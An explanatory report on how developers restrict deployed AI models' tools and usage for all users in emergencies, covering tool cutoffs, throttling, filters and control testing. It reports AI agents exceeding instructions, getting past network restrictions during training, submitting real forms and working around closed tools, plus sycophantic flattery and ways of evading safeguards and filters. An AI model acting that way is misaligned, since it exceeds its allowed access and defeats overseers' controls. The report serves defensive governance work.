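# Restricting a deployed AI model's tools and usage for all users in an emergency

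## What it means to restrict a deployed model for everyone

A company offers an AI model to millions of people, and some of them start using its web browsing for harm, such as compiling strangers' home addresses. The company switches browsing off for all users, and the model still answers questions, drafts letters and writes code.

A global restriction is a limit on a deployed model that applies to everyone who uses it, including the harmless majority, rather than to selected accounts. OpenAI did something close to this when it switched off ChatGPT's browsing in 2023. Global restrictions are a type of deployment correction, the name O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave in *Deployment corrections* to any restriction that a developer places on a model after release in response to danger.

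The three wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and they had catastrophes in mind, such as the release of a pathogen designed with a model's help. They argue for preparing these measures because testing before release can miss dangers. Some appear only when real people use a model and it interacts with other people's software. Others appear months later, when people discover how to get more out of a model than its developer expected, for example by connecting it to outside tools.

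### How a hosted model works, and what a tool call is

Most users of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) never have a copy of it. The weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, sit on servers that the developer owns or rents. Users send text to those servers, which compute a reply and send it back. Ordinary software between the user and the weights checks the account, counts requests, adds the developer's own instructions, and filters what goes in and what comes out. A developer can impose most quick restrictions by changing this software, without changing the weights.

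Users reach the servers through several routes, or surfaces: an app, a website, a programming interface (API) that other companies' software calls, or a partner's cloud. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, advising companies on a US order of June 2026, warned that controlling direct logins would not be enough, because requests also arrive through API calls, internal company tools and autonomous agents. Similarly, a restriction that covers the app but not the API does not apply to all users.

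A language model on its own produces only text. To let it use tools, the developer or customer adds a description of each tool to the model's input, including the tool's name and the information it needs. The model can then request a tool in an agreed format, for example by writing the name of a search tool and a query, which is known as a tool call or function call. Software outside the model recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues and may make another call. An agent is a model that runs in this loop for many steps with little human involvement.

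In an emergency, the developer's control over a tool depends on who runs it. A hosted tool runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop it directly. A customer-run tool runs in the customer's software, so the developer controls only the model's side of the exchange.

Tools also change what a bad output can do. Instructions for filling in a web form have no effect until a person follows them, but a model with a live browser can submit the form itself. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude submitted real forms during tests and internal use. Similarly, a model with code execution can run the programs it writes on an actual machine. Computer use goes furthest, because the model receives images of a screen and returns clicks and keystrokes, which lets it do most of what a person can do on a computer.

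Tool calls are harder for a text filter to judge, because whether a click does damage depends on what the button does, and the text of the call may not show that. Removing the tool avoids the need to judge each call, but it also blocks every legitimate use.

### The five kinds of deployment correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible measures under five headings.

User-based limits restrict who may use the model. A blocklist bars particular people or groups, while an allowlist admits only those named on it. A developer can impose an allowlist after release so that, for instance, emergency services keep their access while everyone else loses it.

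Frequency limits cap how much the model is used without changing the model. The developer can restrict the number of prompts in a given period, function calls the model may make, end users, or applications that others may build on it.

Some capability or feature limits are changes to settings, such as a shorter context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), sessions that reset after a certain number of prompts, or a block on fine-tuning by customers. Output filtering catches dangerous replies, such as code that resembles malware. Limits on autonomy stop a model from setting itself new sub-goals, or restrict it to answering questions when it could previously carry out tasks. Developers can also remove a dangerous ability through further training, which takes longer than changing a setting. O'Brien and colleagues concede in a note that one standard method, training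 on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without deleting the underlying ability.

Use-case limits restrict the purposes a model can be used for. A developer can forbid high-stakes applications or offer narrower versions of the model built for particular jobs. Limits on tools such as web browsing also belong to this category.

Shutdown covers withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the servers that run it, and destroying the model. A developer can add a moratorium, which keeps the model off until independent reviewers approve its return.

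Browsing is a little odd as a use case, because switching it off removes something the model could do for good and bad purposes alike, rather than forbidding a purpose. Capability restriction is the more natural term for switching off or narrowing one thing a model can do while the rest stays available.

The headings also don't show two differences that matter more in an emergency: how many users a measure affects and how much of the model those users lose. The table's placements are judgements about typical cases, and a developer can change most of them by adjusting the settings.

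| Kind of correction | Users it touches | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| User-based limits | From one account to everyone outside an allowlist | The whole model |
| Frequency limits | Everyone in principle, heavy users in practice | Volume and speed |
| Capability or feature limits | Everyone, or chosen groups | One feature, or one class of output |
| Use-case limits | People with the forbidden purpose; everyone, if a tool goes | One purpose, or one tool |
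| Shutdown | Everyone | The whole model |

Throttling, which means limiting how much or how fast people can use a model, affects many users but restricts most of them only slightly. Someone who asks ten questions a day may never notice a cap that a firm running agents around the clock hits within the hour. Throttling suits harms that depend on volume, and O'Brien and colleagues give the example of mass-produced misinformation. It works poorly against a request for a pathogen design, where a single reply may be enough, and for that they prefer output filters. The cap on function calls can throttle an agent or, if set to zero, switch its tools off.

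Safeguard tightening makes refusals or automatic filters stricter, so that more requests fail. The rule applies to everyone but affects only people whose requests resemble the forbidden ones, and it can be hard to know in advance how many people that is. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a stricter classifier, a smaller automatic system that screens requests and replies. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms, so outsiders cannot work out how broad the restriction was. When the classifier blocked a request, an older model,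 Opus 4.8, answered as a fallback.

Switching off a tool for everyone removes it completely, regardless of each user's purpose. When nobody yet knows how the misuse works, the main advantage is that the developer does not have to tell a researcher from a stalker. Developers can also combine approaches, for example by cutting browsing for all users except those on an allowlist, or by restricting autonomy only in high-stakes applications.

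The switches for these restrictions may not exist or work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists deployment corrections among unsolved technical problems.

### Account bans, rollback and limits set at launch

An account ban restricts one user and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes how OpenAI handles requests for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT stops the conversation and displays a warning, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Repeated violations can lead to permanent closure after a separate review. The user can appeal. Bans work well when the developer can trace the harm to particular accounts, but badly when the culprits are unknown or very numerous. In that situation, O'Brien and colleagues suggest admitting only users the developer already trusts.

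Rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. Like a global restriction, it affects all users, but because it changes the whole model, any answer may change, even answers unrelated to the danger. It also helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer who is unsure of this may have to withdraw earlier versions too.

A limit set at launch can look like a later restriction to someone who meets it for the first time. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public when it announced the model. This was a decision about release, since members of the public had no access to lose and had built nothing on Argon.

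Fable 5 had limits of both sorts. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that deliberately blocked many requests the company thought were probably harmless, a larger "safety margin" than in any of its earlier launches. The stricter classifier that followed the Amazon report was a deployment correction. The difference may not matter to a programmer whose request fails, but it does matter to a company that sells a product built on the model. That company could plan around the limits at launch, whereas the later one may break software that is already running. O'Brien and colleagues expect this kind of dependence on a model to grow as more people adopt it and put it to more sensitive uses.

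### Three causes: misuse, the model's own actions, and government orders

People usually picture an emergency caused by users misusing the model. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* describes a restriction aimed at such misuse. In 2026, OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's rules for all users on reconstructions of past mass attacks, including details of the weapons and how the attackers obtained them. In the same announcement, it restricted practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers only, whether or not the question showed violent intent. Both rules tighten safeguards, but only the one on past attacks is a global restriction.

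Unauthorized action by a model is a different problem, because there may be no user at fault. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. Banning whoever set the task would have achieved nothing. In such cases, the developer has to restrict the model or its tools instead. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Southern reports that Anthropic took a narrower step, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

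Those steps concerned internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, including in tests. They are good evidence that a developer can cut tools quickly, but weaker evidence about a public restriction, since no paying customer's software stops working when a developer disconnects its own tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also distinguishes between these settings. It prescribes closed environments for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and protection against misuse and misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) for external deployment.

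A government order can force a restriction that the developer thinks unnecessary. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would disable both models for all customers and leave its other models running.

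In terms of the five headings, the government ordered a user-based limit, but the public got a shutdown of two models. This happened because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can't limit a restriction to certain users if it can't tell who they are. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but that the people who use those customers' applications are much harder to identify.

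The causes can overlap. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because it believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, so a fear of misuse lay behind the order. Anthropic, which had an interest in avoiding a recall, denied that the finding justified one. The order differed from an ordinary response to misuse because the government set the terms, and the company could not restore full access on its own judgement.

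### The developer must control access

All these measures work only when users reach the model through the developer's software. If the weights are published or stolen, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, attach their own browsing tool and leave out the filters. The developer can still switch off browsing in its own app, but that doesn't affect those copies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-source models such as BLOOM and Llama-2 from their framework and call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them.

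It is sometimes possible to restrict copies of a model that the developer doesn't host. A business partner may hold a copy of the weights under contract, and O'Brien and colleagues want such contracts to require the partner to apply the developer's corrections. Cloud companies also have some power over published models, because most large deployments run on their computers and they can shut down a customer's servers. But this stops only one operator at a time and doesn't affect copies on people's own hardware. Models that resist modification after release might preserve some safeguards in the copies, but Reuel and colleagues list those as an open problem too.

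Restricting a hosted model also achieves less when models with published weights have the same abilities. When Anthropic tested the one working exploit from the Amazon report, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Suspending Fable 5 therefore left that particular ability available in other models.

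## Building the controls: where a tool or a usage rate can be cut

Suppose someone types a stranger's name into a chat app and asks for the person's current address. A rate limiter checks how much the account has used lately, and an input filter scores the text for signs of misuse. The developer's software then assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with a search call, and a server runs the search, connecting to the web to fetch a page. The page's text becomes part of the model's input. The model may search several more times before it writes an answer, which goes through an output filter before it appears on the screen.

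The exact order varies between companies, but a developer who wants to stop or slow browsing can act at any of these points. The points differ in how soon a cut takes effect and what still gets through.

### Instructions and the tool list

The model's instructions are the easiest thing to change. The developer can add a line telling the model not to browse, for example, and the line applies from the next request that includes it. The developer can do this even for customers who write their own instructions. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's API already adds its own passage to the instructions whenever a customer includes the computer use tool.

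Instructing the model not to use a tool leaves the tool working, so the restriction holds only if the model follows the instruction. Anthropic warns customers that Claude sometimes follows commands in a web page or an image even when they conflict with the customer's instructions. A user with a clever enough prompt might also get the model to ignore the instruction.

Removing the tool from the list is a firmer control. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for companies that build agents, explains that built-in search stays off when the tool is missing from the list, even if the prompt asks for a search. The developer writes the list in its own app, so it can remove browsing for all users starting with their next message. In the API, each customer sends a list with the request, so the developer has to either reject requests that name the tool or ignore that entry. Rejecting requests visibly breaks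 the customer's software. Ignoring the entry keeps the software running, but the customer may not notice that answers now come without a search.

OpenAI also offers a "cached" mode, between on and off, in which the tool searches saved web content and never accesses the live internet. This may do little about the stranger's address, since a saved page can contain it too. It does more against a model that takes unauthorized actions, because the model can't submit a form through a saved copy of a page.

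A developer who relied on such a setting in an emergency would have to account for older versions of the tool. OpenAI still lets customers who built on an earlier search tool use it, and that version ignores the cached-only setting and behaves as if live access were on. A specialised search model on an older interface always retrieves information from the web before it replies and has no live-access control. If OpenAI's emergency switch only forced the new setting, customers using either of these would still be able to browse the web.

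Blocking particular websites is a narrower measure. OpenAI lets a customer list up to 100 domains to allow or up to 100 to block. A developer could impose a similar list on all users, for instance to block sites that sell personal records, but it would need to override customers' own lists. An older version of Anthropic's search documentation describes a suitable arrangement, though it applies within a customer's organisation. The organisation sets a list, and a single request can narrow that list but not widen it.

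Anthropic's *Server tools* notes that an entry in such a list naming one section of a website works for search but never matches anything for web fetch, the tool that opens a specific page. Blocking only the directory section of a site would therefore still let the fetch tool open it.

### The server and its outgoing connection

The surest place to cut off a hosted tool is the server that runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists web search, web fetch and code execution as hosted tools. If Anthropic's servers stop running searches, no prompt, instruction or tool list can restore them. The cut also applies to every surface that depends on the same servers.

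Anthropic's API can already report that a search did not run. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists error codes for searches that exceed a rate limit and for searches that hit an internal error. The API still marks the whole response as a success and puts the error inside it, so a customer who monitors only failed requests would not see that searching had stopped.

Hosted tools can also depend on one another. In recent versions of Anthropic's search, the model by default writes a short program that runs the search and discards irrelevant results, so the search happens inside code execution. If Anthropic disabled code execution in a hurry, it would probably disable the default search too, but customers who had chosen direct search calls might keep theirs.

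The model may have a second route to the web. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a hosted workspace in which OpenAI's models work by proposing typed commands. The standard programs there include curl, which fetches web addresses and is unaffected by switching off the search server.

OpenAI therefore sends all outgoing requests from these workspaces through one central checkpoint, which enforces a list of permitted destinations and lets the company see the traffic. The model receives only placeholders for passwords and keys, and the checkpoint fills in the real values when a request goes to an approved destination.

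Closing that checkpoint stops far more than browsing, because agents also use the network to install software and call other companies' services. It also has the advantage of affecting agents in the middle of a task, since each new connection has to pass through it. Xu and colleagues don't report how quickly a policy change takes effect. Pages the agent has already downloaded stay in the workspace, and traffic to permitted destinations continues. Network limits can also fail, as they did when one of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot during training.

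### Tools that run on the customer's side

Most tool use runs on the customer's systems rather than on a developer's tool server. Anthropic writes that the "vast majority" of it involves tools that customers define and run themselves. The customer's software carries out each action and sends the result back in a new request, and Anthropic never receives the tool's code.

If the tool is a browser, the developer can't switch it off directly. It can train or instruct the model to refuse, filter the model's calls before they are sent, filter the results that come back, or limit the customer's account. The developer can't prevent a click once the call has left its servers.

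Anthropic's computer-use tool is a set of 17 small tools for actions such as taking screenshots, moving the mouse and typing, and the model can send a short sequence of these actions in one reply. Anthropic advises customers who want a person to approve important actions to check before each one runs, because a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. For the same reason, a filter on the developer's side has to check the batch before sending it.

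Anthropic could still cut off this toolset fairly cleanly by refusing any request that declares it. Customers could respond by describing equivalent tools of their own. These would work, but less well, because Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the published versions.

OpenAI would have a harder time cutting off computer use. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it recommends that customers skip the special computer tool and give the model an ordinary function that accepts a script, which the customer's software then runs on a desktop or in a browser. Software that checks only a tool's type can't distinguish this function, called "exec_py" in OpenAI's example, from one that looks up an order or calculates a tax bill. OpenAI could refuse all customer functions, but that would stop a great deal of harmless business software. Otherwise, it would have to judge each function's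 purpose from its description and the scripts the model writes.

A developer can also act on what a tool sends back to the model. Anthropic runs classifiers on the output of its computer-use tools, such as screenshots, to look for prompt injection (commands that an attacker has planted in a page for the model to follow). When the classifiers flag something, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic built this to protect customers, who can ask to have it turned off, but a developer could also check tool output for signs of a forbidden task, such as a screenshot of a people-search site.

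Some cases fall between the two kinds. OpenAI's customers can rent a browser from a partner such as Browserbase, or use one that OpenAI hosts. In Anthropic's own app, Claude acts on the user's desktop with no protective barrier, although it asks before opening each application and by default cannot open some sensitive ones, such as trading platforms. Anthropic wrote the app, so it can presumably withdraw the feature even though the clicks happen on the user's machine.

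| Tool | Where it runs | What the developer can cut |
|---|---|---|
| Web search in OpenAI's or Anthropic's API | The developer's servers | The search itself |
| Browser hosted by OpenAI | OpenAI's servers | The browser |
| Browser rented from a partner | The partner's servers | The model's calls, unless the partner agrees to close the browser |
| Anthropic's computer-use toolset | The customer's machines | Requests that declare the toolset |
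| A function the customer wrote | The customer's machines | The model's replies, or the account |
| Computer use in Anthropic's own app | The user's desktop | The feature in the app |

### Partner clouds

Many companies reach a model through Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of its developer, and a tool with the same name may then run on different servers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs its own web search for models on its Bedrock service. By default, this search answers from an index and a store of saved pages inside AWS, and it has its own setting and permission for live access. Shutting down the developer's own search servers would not stop searches on Bedrock, so the developer would have to ask AWS to stop them.

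The tools on offer also differ between clouds. An earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation lists web search for Claude Mythos Preview on Microsoft's and Google's clouds but not on Amazon's. Computer use varies less, because someone else's software carries out the model's actions. In Microsoft's guide to an older OpenAI computer-use model on Azure, the customer's code carries out each action, as it does when customers use OpenAI directly.

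Before any emergency, a developer needs a list of who runs each tool, for each model and cloud, and whom to call. The contract terms that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for partners holding a copy of the weights should also cover tools.

### Stale settings and agents already at work

Large services run on many machines. Looking up every setting for every request would be slow, so each machine usually keeps a local copy and refreshes it from time to time. This caching, which is different from the saved web pages above, delays a cut. If the copies last five minutes, for example, some users will still see browsing on offer almost five minutes after the developer has switched it off. A phone app may hold an old setting for longer.

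A second check at the server that runs the tool removes most of the danger from machines with outdated settings. Such a machine may still offer browsing to the model, but the server will reject the search call. Customer-run tools have no such server, so outdated settings in front of the model matter more for them.

A new rule can also miss agents that are already running. OpenAI has a background mode for research tasks that take several minutes, and the customer collects the answer later. The request has already passed the rate limiter and the input filter, so if the developer applies a new rule only when requests arrive, the agent can finish all its remaining searches under the old one.

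Customer-run tools are easier to interrupt between steps, because after each one the customer's software has to send the results back in a new request, which the developer can refuse. A hosted tool can run for many rounds within one request. Anthropic caps the number of rounds, and when the model reaches the cap, the API returns an unfinished response. The customer must send this back for the work to continue, and new rules can apply at that point. The cap is higher for batch jobs, which are large sets of requests that customers submit for processing together, so those can run for more rounds before they come back.

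An agent stopped halfway through a task may have sent only the first of two linked forms, or moved only half the files in a folder. With Anthropic's API, an unfinished response can also end with a tool call that has not run yet, and the API rejects the customer's next request if that tool is missing from it. A customer who reacts to a restriction by deleting the tool from the list can therefore lose the whole task, when leaving it in place might have meant losing only the search.

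### When a tool the model expects is gone

The developer can remove a tool from the list, or leave it there and have each call return an error. With an error, the model's input at least shows that something failed. Anthropic's computer-use guide describes what happens when one click in a batch fails. The customer's software reports the failure, skips the remaining actions and returns a fixed message for each, saying that it did not run because an earlier action failed. Claude then has a record of what succeeded and plans again on its next turn.

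Replanning helps an agent recover when a button has moved, but it can also lead the agent to work around a tool the developer has closed on purpose. An agent that loses its browsing tool may use curl if it still has a command line, or open a browser if it controls a desktop. To stop browsing, the developer has to close every route to the web that the developer controls, then instruct the model that browsing is off and that it should tell the user so.

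If the tool is simply removed, a model may still try to call it. Anthropic tells customers to return an error when Claude calls a computer action they have withheld, so this presumably happens, although Anthropic does not say how often. The model may also answer without the tool. According to AWS, when a page is missing from its store, a model may either notify the user or build a response from the best information it has. Building a response is worse for someone who asks about today's flight times or a drug recall, since an answer from old training data can look just like one from a fresh search. Testing before an emergency can show whether a given model reliably tells users when it could not look something up.

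### Throttling and the token bucket

A developer can also leave browsing on but slow it down. Anthropic limits request rates with the token bucket, a method common across the internet (*Rate limits*). A token here is a permit to send a request, not a piece of text that a language model processes. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most *B* permits. Each request uses one, and new permits are added at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, a request fails or has to wait.

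A customer starts with at most *B* permits and gains at most *rt* more in time *t*, so no more than *B* + *rt* requests get through in that time.

A bucket that holds 100 permits and refills at 60 a minute lets through at most 100 + 60 × 60 = 3,700 requests in an hour. If the developer cuts both numbers to a tenth in an emergency, to a bucket of 10 and a refill of 6 a minute, the hourly maximum falls to 10 + 6 × 60 = 370. This doesn't affect ordinary chat, but an agent working through a long list of names slows to a tenth of its former speed.

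An abuser can get round a per-account limit by opening more accounts. Twenty throttled accounts can send 20 × 370 = 7,400 requests an hour, twice what one account could send before the restriction. Anthropic sets its limits for each organisation, so adding users to one organisation doesn't raise its limit, but twenty separately registered organisations would each get their own. The developer can try to link the accounts, or set a single limit on all use of the model. A single limit caps the total, but abusers who send requests quickly enough use up the allowance that other people need.

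Bucket size matters mostly over short periods. In the first minute, the looser settings allow 160 requests and the tighter ones allow 16. After an hour, the refill rate accounts for nearly all of the total. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a customer whose software sends ten requests at once can hit the limit after sending far fewer than 60 that minute.

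A bucket that counts requests doesn't directly limit searches, because one request can set off several. Anthropic estimates one to three searches for a single fact, and ten or more for research that compares several things. At ten searches each, the 370 requests that pass the tighter limit could still produce 3,700 searches an hour. To slow browsing in particular, the developer has to count searches. Anthropic already does this for batch jobs, where it throttles each organisation's web searches to protect shared capacity. Lowering that kind of limit for everyone would slow browsing without affecting ordinary conversation.

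Customers can set their own cap on searches per turn, but a developer shouldn't rely on it. The cap is optional, it isn't available in Anthropic's service for managed agents, and when a turn spans several requests, it doesn't count earlier searches that the model ran from inside a program.

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which throttling is the immediate response. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical. Unknown people use them for a campaign to destabilise a small country and for industrial espionage. The company restores the old limit, with exceptions for safety-critical customers it had already approved. It can do this before it identifies the culprits because the danger came from the agents' ability to keep running. Over the next several months, the company identifies the culprits, adds further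 restrictions and tracking, and then lifts the limit. The limit would have been less effective if the culprits had registered more accounts.

### Filters and where to set the threshold

Filters judge the content of requests and replies, and leave the tool and the usage rate unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several kinds and ranks their running costs without giving figures. The simplest is a general language model with a prompt asking whether a text is harmful. A developer can set one up quickly, but running a second model on every request takes computing power and delays the answer. A classifier trained for the job takes longer to build, but it is usually cheaper to run and can check a reply while the main model is still writing it. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal calculations instead of its text, are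 the cheapest to run. However, probes can miss unfamiliar cases, and developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

The best-known trained system is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025. Anthropic wrote rules for what was permitted and what was not (the "constitution"), used them to generate artificial examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. The Forum reports that the system defended against universal jailbreaks, meaning single tricks that unlock many forbidden answers, over thousands of hours of attempts by human testers. Anthropic included examples of permitted text to help the classifiers learn where the boundary lies and leave harmless requests alone.

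Many of these filters produce a score, for example an estimated probability that a request is harmful, and block everything above a threshold. Tightening the safeguard can be as simple as lowering that threshold. The filter then catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones that look similar, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

When a model is popular, even a small rate of false blocks affects many people. If a service handles 10 million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and its filter wrongly blocks 0.1%, that is 10,000 false blocks a day. If a lower threshold raises the rate to 1%, the number rises to 100,000.

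Whether lowering the threshold is worth it depends on how many more harmful requests the filter stops, which is harder to find out. If 2,000 of the 10 million requests are harmful and the lower threshold raises the share caught from 80% to 95%, the filter stops 300 more harmful requests a day and 90,000 more harmless ones, or 300 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Many people would accept that ratio to block recipes for a pathogen, but it is much less obvious that it is acceptable for home addresses. What users lose when their harmless requests are blocked depends on the fallback the developer gives them.

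Moving a threshold only requires changing a setting, so it can take effect about as soon as the machines load the new value. The change helps only if the classifier already scores the dangerous requests higher than ordinary ones. If an attack scores as low as ordinary requests, a threshold low enough to catch it would also block much of normal use. The developer then has to collect examples of the attack and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the report from Amazon.

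Even a well-trained filter has trouble detecting misuse that is split into steps. The Forum notes that people can get around prompted language-model filters by dividing a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Browsing suits this approach. A filter that checks one call at a time will pass a search for a person's name, another for their employer and a third for their street, because each search is unremarkable on its own.

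## Testing the controls before they are needed

There is little public evidence that AI companies have tested their emergency restrictions, and most of it comes from one survey question in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, and its index grades nine AI companies on safety, based partly on a questionnaire that the companies fill in themselves.

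Companies answer the question by ticking which of five parts of an emergency response capability they have. A company that ticks the part on global restrictions claims to have maintained and tested the ability to tighten safeguards quickly and "restrict specific capabilities (e.g. web-browsing) globally". It also claims to have successfully tested throttling or capability restriction in the past 12 months, including on internal deployments.

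The other parts are a tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, a full live drill or simulation in the past year, a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks such as cyberattacks.

Companies answered the same question in a Future of Life Institute survey in July 2025, and again that December for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

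| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Ticked four parts, but not the live drill | Ticked all five | Ticked all five |
| OpenAI | Described its abilities in prose | Described its abilities in prose | Described its abilities in prose |
| Anthropic | No survey answers | Pointed to its policies | Pointed to its policies |
| xAI | Ticked rollback and restriction | Returned the survey, but no answer here | No survey answers |
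| Google DeepMind | No survey answers | Returned the survey, but no answer here | Returned the survey, but no answer here |
| Meta | No survey answers | No survey answers | Returned the survey, but no answer here |

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which the Institute also graded in July 2026, did not return the survey. So Z.ai was the only one of the nine companies to tick the box for restrictions in 2026.

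A company that gives no answer may still have the ability. xAI ticked the box in July 2025 but gave no answer five months later, and it seems more likely that someone skipped the question than that xAI removed its controls.

### What a tick covers

Z.ai's ticks are also weaker evidence than they look, because the printed answer gives no date, result or link to a document that readers could use to check the company's claims.

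One tick also covers several claims. The Future of Life Institute split Z.ai's five ticks into seven statements in its December 2025 grading sheet, two of them from the box on restrictions. Those two still combine different things. The required test can be of either throttling or capability restriction, so a company that had briefly slowed its API when traffic was low could tick the box without ever having switched off browsing.

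The 12-hour limit applies only to rollback. The only time requirement for restrictions is "rapidly", and a company that needs three days could honestly think that rapid. The question also doesn't define "globally", which could mean in every country or on every product and platform, including partner clouds and older versions of a tool. In Z.ai's case, it can't include copies that other people run, because the company publishes the weights of many of its GLM models.

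Anthropic's answer refers readers to its safety policy and transparency pages, and in 2026 also to its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of that framework, staff who identify a possible incident notify an "AI Incident Commander" and assemble a team of specialists. This is evidence of a plan and a person in charge, but not that anyone has tested the emergency controls.

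OpenAI says it can roll back models globally and restrict functions, "such as tool use or capability throttling". It also describes formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff, but mentions no live drill or 24-hour contacts with government. It describes no test of the restrictions, and its only example of a control in use is a rollback.

### The GPT-4o rollback of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI rolled back the update because of this mistake in training, not because of customer misuse, an unauthorized action by the model or a government order.

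OpenAI gives the timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday they began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

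The episode is decent evidence that OpenAI can replace a model for a very large number of people. It also shows that the layers described in the previous section can take different amounts of time to change, since the new instructions went out within hours of the decision and the replacement model took a day.

But the rollback took about twice the 12 hours that the survey question allows. OpenAI says it went slowly to keep the service stable, so it might manage a faster rollback in a worse emergency, but this one doesn't show that it can. The example was also out of date by the 2026 survey. OpenAI's answers to that survey mention something it published in early May 2026, more than 12 months after the rollback. OpenAI wrote in the earlier surveys that the rollback happened "within the last year", and changed this to "last year" in 2026.

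A successful rollback is little evidence that switching off a tool will work. In a rollback, the developer sends requests to a different model and can leave the tools, the tool servers and the customers' software unchanged. Restricting a tool changes those parts, so a rollback doesn't test how they will handle it.

Nobody was trying to get around the change, either. A user who got the flattering version for an extra day probably hadn't sought it out, but someone using browsing to find a victim's address has a reason to try the app, then the website, then the API, until one works.

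A small trial can come out well because it measures the wrong thing. Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### When the emergency switch causes the outage

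An untested control can also cause damage, as Cloudflare found in December 2025. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its engineers were responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Dane Knecht, the company's chief technology officer, describes what went wrong in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025).

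Cloudflare's engineers wanted the company's firewall to examine more of each incoming request, and began releasing the change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger portions. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off.

Cloudflare sent this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds, with no gradual stage. The change acted as a killswitch, Cloudflare's standard way to disable a malfunctioning firewall rule. Nobody had ever used the killswitch on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare's older software skipped the rule, then crashed when it looked for results that the rule had not produced.

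Websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles began returning errors at 08:47 UTC. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later. The faulty code had been there for years.

An AI developer's switches could fail the same way Cloudflare's did, although one outage doesn't show how often such switches fail. A developer that has switched off web search several times may never have switched off code execution. Other parts of the system, including search, may expect results from code execution, just as Cloudflare's software expected results from the part that was switched off. The developer therefore has to test the switch on each tool separately.

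The outage also shows a conflict between speed and caution. Engineers normally release a change to a few machines first, so that a fault affects few people. An emergency setting goes to every machine at once because the danger continues while a restriction spreads. A short first stage is often a good compromise. For example, the developer could apply the restriction to 1% of its machines, watch the error rate for two minutes, and then apply it to the rest. If users make a million browsing calls a day, the delay lets through about 1,400 more calls. That is probably acceptable for most kinds of misuse, although a developer might refuse to wait if a single call could do enormous harm.

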